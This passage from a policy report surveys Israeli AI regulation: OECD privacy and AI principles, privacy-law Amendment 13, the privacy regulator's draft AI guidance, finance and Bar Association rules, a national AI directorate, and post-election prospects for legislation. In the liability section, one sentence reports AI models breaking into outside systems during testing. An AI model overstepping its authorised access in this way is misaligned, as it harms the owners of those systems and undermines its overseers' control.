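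Registering every system would fit poorly with a risk-based approach, since a film recommender and a diagnostic tool would face the same initial duty. The case for bans is stronger. Some uses may threaten rights so severely that a company's risk management cannot make them acceptable, and others, such as emotion-recognition software, rest on doubtful science. The researchers suggested that some bans could be temporary and end once the risks were better understood and had fallen. Temporary bans would partly address the ministry's worry that legislation would lock in premature rules.

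The two groups are closer on who should lead. Shwartz-Altshuler and colleagues wanted the Ministry of Justice to take over the legislation, arguing that the innovation ministry exists to promote industry, while regulation should aim to protect people. Gil and Mimran wanted the justice ministry's legal counsel and legislation department to guide other ministries in applying their common method. The final policy left the innovation ministry in charge.

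Neither the ministry nor the institute set a date or a test for moving to legislation. Shwartz-Altshuler and colleagues proposed a first step that did not depend on agreement about a horizontal law. The justice ministry would set a timetable for updating the laws on copyright, privacy, evidence and government procurement, and would address questions such as who owns a work made with AI and when a company must tell customers they are talking to a machine.

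## OECD work and Israeli practice since 2024

### The OECD's comparison of privacy and AI principles

By mid-2024, Shmerling Magazanik had joined the OECD's Data Governance and Privacy Unit. While Israelis debated whether AI needed a new law, she was working on data protection, which already applies to any AI system that uses personal data. The foreword to the OECD's *AI, data governance and privacy* (2024) lists her among six members of the organisation's secretariat who led the drafting. It also lists Winston Maxwell of the French engineering school Télécom Paris as a major outside contributor.

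The OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved the text on 20 June 2024. It is an institutional document that does not attribute passages to individual writers. Reuven Eidelman of Israel's Privacy Protection Authority was one of three co-chairs of the expert group that advised the drafters, but the text does not assess Israel's policy, and its survey of national measures has no entry for Israel.

The OECD has non-binding principles on both privacy and AI. It adopted its Privacy Guidelines in 1980 and revised them in 2013, and it adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in May 2024. The paper matches the five AI principles that concern values with privacy rules that deal with the same problems. These include some rules that the Privacy Guidelines do not spell out but that national laws have since made standard, such as data minimisation, which means processing no more personal data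 than the purpose requires.

| AI principle | Where privacy law overlaps | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and well-being | Courts weigh a system's social benefits against its intrusion on privacy | Effects on jobs and the environment mostly fall outside privacy law |
| Human rights, fairness and privacy | Regulators already examine systems for discrimination | The two fields define fairness differently |
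| Transparency and explainability | People need to understand a decision in order to contest it | Privacy law has little to do with explanations that help developers improve a model |
| Robustness, security and safety | Both fields want protection against leaks and attacks | Robust models usually need large datasets, which can conflict with data minimisation |
| Accountability | Both fields rely on risk assessments and record-keeping | AI records cover a system's design and testing, while privacy records cover only the handling of personal data |

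Specialists in AI policy usually call a system fair if its results do not disadvantage particular groups, so they look for bias in the data and the model. Privacy specialists are more concerned with whether an organisation deceives people or uses their data in ways they would not reasonably expect. Discrimination is one form of unfairness among several. A bank's credit model could therefore be equally accurate for men and women and still be unfair in the privacy sense, if the bank had trained it on records that customers supplied for another purpose.

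AI policy and privacy law also give transparency different legal weight. In AI policy, it is good practice to tell people that they are dealing with AI and to help them understand and challenge the result. Under privacy law, an organisation must by law tell people what it will do with their data by the time it collects the data. Israel has both versions, the first in the ethics principles of its 2023 policy and the second in its Protection of Privacy Law.

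The drafters show that privacy regulators were acting on AI before most countries had AI laws. In March 2023 Italy's regulator barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and lifted the order a month later after the company made changes. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission obtained an order requiring Amazon to delete certain voice recordings and location data collected through its Alexa app and barring it from training algorithms on them. The drafters also think AI officials could learn from privacy regulators' long experience in weighing competing rights.

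Some of the examples show the limits of these powers. South Korea's regulator fined OpenAI about $3,000 for failing to report a data breach, a trivial sum for such a company. Some privacy rights are also hard to apply to trained models. A chatbot may invent false details about a person, and the developer may be unable to find and remove the data responsible. The drafters ask whether the person's right to correction would then require deleting the whole model, but do not answer.

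They mainly recommend that AI and privacy officials work together, because new AI laws could otherwise duplicate or contradict privacy law. A country could follow this advice whether it regulates AI through a horizontal law or sector by sector.

Shmerling Magazanik also contributed to *Six crucial policy considerations for AI, data governance, and privacy*, a post on the OECD's AI website that presents the report to a wider audience. A disclaimer states that its opinions are not necessarily those of the OECD. The post does not discuss Israel either.

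### Stronger enforcement of privacy law

In Israel, the largest change in binding law since the 2023 policy has come through privacy law. Amendment 13 took effect on 14 August 2025, as Levush (2025) reported for the Library of Congress in *Israel: Amendment to Privacy Protection Law Goes into Effect*. It gave the Privacy Protection Authority new powers to investigate and impose sanctions itself. The reform does not single out AI, but several of its changes affect companies that build or use it:

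- Personal information now means any data about someone whom a person could identify with reasonable effort, including location data and online identifiers.
- Organisations must tell people more when asking for data, including what happens if they refuse and that they have a right to see and correct their records.
- Public bodies, data brokers and organisations that process sensitive data on a large scale must appoint a privacy protection officer. The officer works independently and reports to senior management, according to IAPP's *Israel marks a new era in privacy law*.
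- Nobody may process data from a database without permission from the organisation that controls it.

The Israel Tech Policy Institute, by then called FPF-Israel, published interviews on how the reform would work in practice and a table of violations and sanctions, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The Israeli law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande wrote in its review of 2025 that the authority had begun enforcement across the market. That statement covers privacy law in general and does not indicate how often the authority has acted against AI systems.

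### The privacy regulator's draft guidance on AI

On 28 April 2025, the Privacy Protection Authority published draft guidance on how the privacy statute applies to AI systems. The draft sets out how the authority interprets the existing law when it investigates, supervises and imposes sanctions, and would not create new duties. A court could interpret the law differently, but a company that ignored the guidance would risk a penalty for breaking the statute. The guidance would therefore have more force than the ethics principles in the 2023 policy.

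The authority's guide was still a draft in March 2026, according to the Israeli chapter of Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, a legal reference book. The law firm MoFo's list of Israeli AI instruments includes other guides from the authority, one dated February 2026, but no final version of this one.

In the authority's view, the law covers the training and use of any model that stores or processes personal information, even by mistake. It also covers what a system infers about someone. If a bank's model estimated a loan applicant's risk of default, that estimate would be personal information about her, although she never supplied it.

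Much of the draft concerns consent. Before relying on it, an organisation would have to explain how the system uses the person's data, as far as technical limits allow, and describe each purpose, including training. It would also have to tell people they are talking to a machine if this could significantly affect their decision to consent. The authority wants separate, active consent for any purpose beyond what people would reasonably expect. In deciding what AI developers must do, it cites a 2012 Supreme Court judgment on the constitutional right to privacy, given in an appeal by the municipality of Hadera.

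Under the draft, scraping (automatically collecting) personal data from websites to train AI would be unlawful without informed consent, and posting something online would not usually count as consent. A company could not, for example, train face recognition software on names and photographs that people had put on a social network. Scraping against a site's terms might also break Amendment 13's ban on using a database without permission, and could be a crime.

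Privacy laws abroad usually offer several legal bases for using personal data, and the OECD report describes "legitimate interests" as the one considered most suitable for generative AI. This basis lets developers use data without consent if they have a proper purpose, need the data for it and do not intrude disproportionately on people's rights. An Israeli developer could still invoke statutory defences such as good faith, but the authority would make these harder to establish for high-risk systems. On this point the draft is stricter on developers than many foreign laws. The stricter position would partly address the fear of Shwartz-Altshuler and colleagues that weak rules would make Israel a testing ground for tools banned abroad, but only for uses involving personal data and only if the authority keeps it in the final text.

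The draft also covers the public bodies that the 2023 policy leaves out. A state authority would need authorisation in law to use AI in a way that infringes privacy, and the use would have to be proportionate. Similar conditions would have applied to several of the welfare systems in Tamir's 2020 report. They would not address problems with those systems that involve no breach of privacy, such as decisions that nobody can explain.

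Finally, the authority recommends that organisations appoint a privacy protection officer, assess a system's effects on privacy before work begins, and design the system to protect privacy from the start. It expects that organisations training AI models will often process enough sensitive data that they must appoint an officer. In this part of the draft, the authority cites the OECD report that Shmerling Magazanik helped to write. This links her OECD work directly to Israeli practice, but the link is slight because the citation is a footnote to a collective report.

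The Israel Democracy Institute responded in comments to the authority on 3 August 2025, asking for sharper definitions and for the guidance to distinguish between types of AI products and uses. The request reflects a difficulty in applying a general statute to AI, because the same rule on consent has to work for both a hospital's diagnostic tool and a shopping chatbot.

The authority has also issued advice that is plainly soft law. In early 2026 it published a guide to privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations use data while exposing less of it. For instance, several banks could search jointly for money laundering without seeing each other's customer records, according to Ynetnews' *How AI threatens our privacy*. The OECD drafters had named the same technologies as a promising area for cooperation. In the guide, the authority warns that they cannot guarantee anonymity, since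 someone may re-identify people by combining a dataset with outside information. In July 2026 the authority issued recommendations for people who use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It warned that agents increase the risks to privacy, security and human control.

### Rules for banks and lawyers

Finance is the fullest example of sector-based regulation. The banking supervisor issued its binding directive on model risk in August 2024. In December 2025, the inter-ministerial team on AI in finance published its final report, which recommends stricter treatment of high-risk uses and includes risk-management tools for financial institutions. According to MoFo, the team wants banks and other regulated institutions to remain responsible for the AI systems they use, even when another company supplies them.

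This would help close the accountability gap that Tamir described. A customer would know whom to hold responsible, and the bank would have a reason to demand information and guarantees from its supplier. However, the report is advice to regulators, and each financial supervisor still has to decide whether to turn the recommendations into rules for its own institutions.

Professions can also regulate their own use of AI. In September 2026 the ethics committee of the Israel Bar Association issued an opinion for the country's roughly 100,000 lawyers. *אסור לתת לסוכני AI לנהל לכם את התיק* ("You must not let AI agents run your case"; Dobrovitsky, 2026) reports that lawyers may use AI as a tool, but may not leave legal decisions, independent advice or confidential information to it without close human supervision. The opinion's narrow scope allows it to be specific about human oversight, which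 the 2023 policy could describe only in general terms. The Bar can also discipline its members for ethics breaches, a power that the innovation ministry does not have over AI companies.

### A national AI directorate

On 21 September 2025 the government adopted the main recommendations of a national committee on AI headed by Yaakov Nagel. In Decision 3375 it created a national AI directorate in the Prime Minister's Office to coordinate and guide the government's AI work. Its head would report directly to the prime minister. The directorate was to receive 13 million shekels for the rest of 2025 and 120 million for 2026, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Implementing AI in the Israeli Public Service from a Comparative Perspective*.

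The Israel Tech Policy Institute had said that soft law would work only with funding and staff, and had found that the knowledge centre lacked both. The directorate has a substantial budget and a more senior position in government, but it is separate from the knowledge centre, and its budget does not show that the centre received money or staff of its own. The directorate's mandate to coordinate the government's AI work also does not by itself give it the power to settle disputes between regulators, which Gil and Mimran considered the main thing missing from the 2023 structure.

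The decision followed a public debate about a finance ministry statement that AI was likely to replace about 20,000 civil servants, roughly a third of ministry employees, in the coming years. Most of them hold administrative and policy posts. Even if the forecast proves too high, it makes the gap in the 2023 policy more serious, because officials wrote that policy for private companies and the state now expects to use AI in much of its own work.

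### Binding law after the 2026 election

Israel still has no general AI statute, and MoFo's list includes none for any single sector. It has signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Privacy Protection Authority describes as the first international treaty on the subject. Signing signals an intention to join, but the convention would bind Israel only after ratification, and people harmed by an AI system would probably need domestic legislation to benefit from it.

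Until then, courts have to apply older laws to damage caused by AI. Barnea Jaffa Lande concluded from Israeli and foreign developments in 2025 that AI companies and their managers bear the liability. Liability is less settled for systems that act on their own. In 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing, Kahan asked whether an injured party could sue the developer in Israel and described the legal questions as unprecedented (*הסיוט של OpenAI ואנת'רופיק רק מתחיל*, "The nightmare of OpenAI and Anthropic is only beginning"). The 2023 policy had noted the same difficulty under accountability but left it to existing law.

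The Knesset has considered at least one binding rule on a specific use of AI. In June 2026 its Constitution Committee began discussing compulsory labels on deepfakes in election advertising. The acting director-general of the Central Elections Committee warned that anyone with a phone could fabricate a picture of him voting for a particular party, as Gabai (2026) reported for the news site Kikar HaShabbat. The labelling duty resembles a measure that Shwartz-Altshuler and colleagues had proposed for a horizontal law, but would apply only to election material.

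The election later that year did not immediately change the situation. On 18 November, the new Knesset gave preliminary approval to its first bills, including ones to repeal laws on judicial appointments, the government's legal adviser and broadcasting. None of the bills described in Israelinfo's *Кнессет 26 созыва утвердил в предварительном чтении первые законопроекты* ("The 26th Knesset approved its first bills in a preliminary reading") concerned AI.

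On 6 December Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief, told the president that he had formed a government to replace Benjamin Netanyahu's. Lubell and Scheer (2026) reported in *Israel's Eisenkot announces new government, set to unseat Netanyahu* that it still needed to win a confidence vote. Eisenkot planned to start with a minority government, which could make contested legislation hard to pass, and broaden it later. The AI directorate is more exposed to the change than the Privacy Protection Authority is. The directorate's head answers to the prime minister, and a new government could replace the decision that created it, whereas only the Knesset can take away the powers that Amendment 13 gave the Authority.

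Galit Wellner, a philosopher of technology, argues for reversing the order of the 2023 policy by passing a general AI law first and fitting sector laws within it. This order has a practical advantage because a general law could set minimum duties for uses that no regulator covers and determine which rule prevails when two regulators disagree. Sector laws could then add detail where needed, such as for diagnoses or loan decisions.

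The privacy statute offers some evidence of how a general AI law might work. It dates from 1981, yet the privacy authority can apply it to scraping and model training through guidance, while the banking supervisor adds its own rules. A general AI law could be similarly broad, which would reduce the ministry's worry about locking in early rules. But the privacy statute took more than a decade to reform, and companies still had no final guidance on AI more than a year after the authority published its draft.
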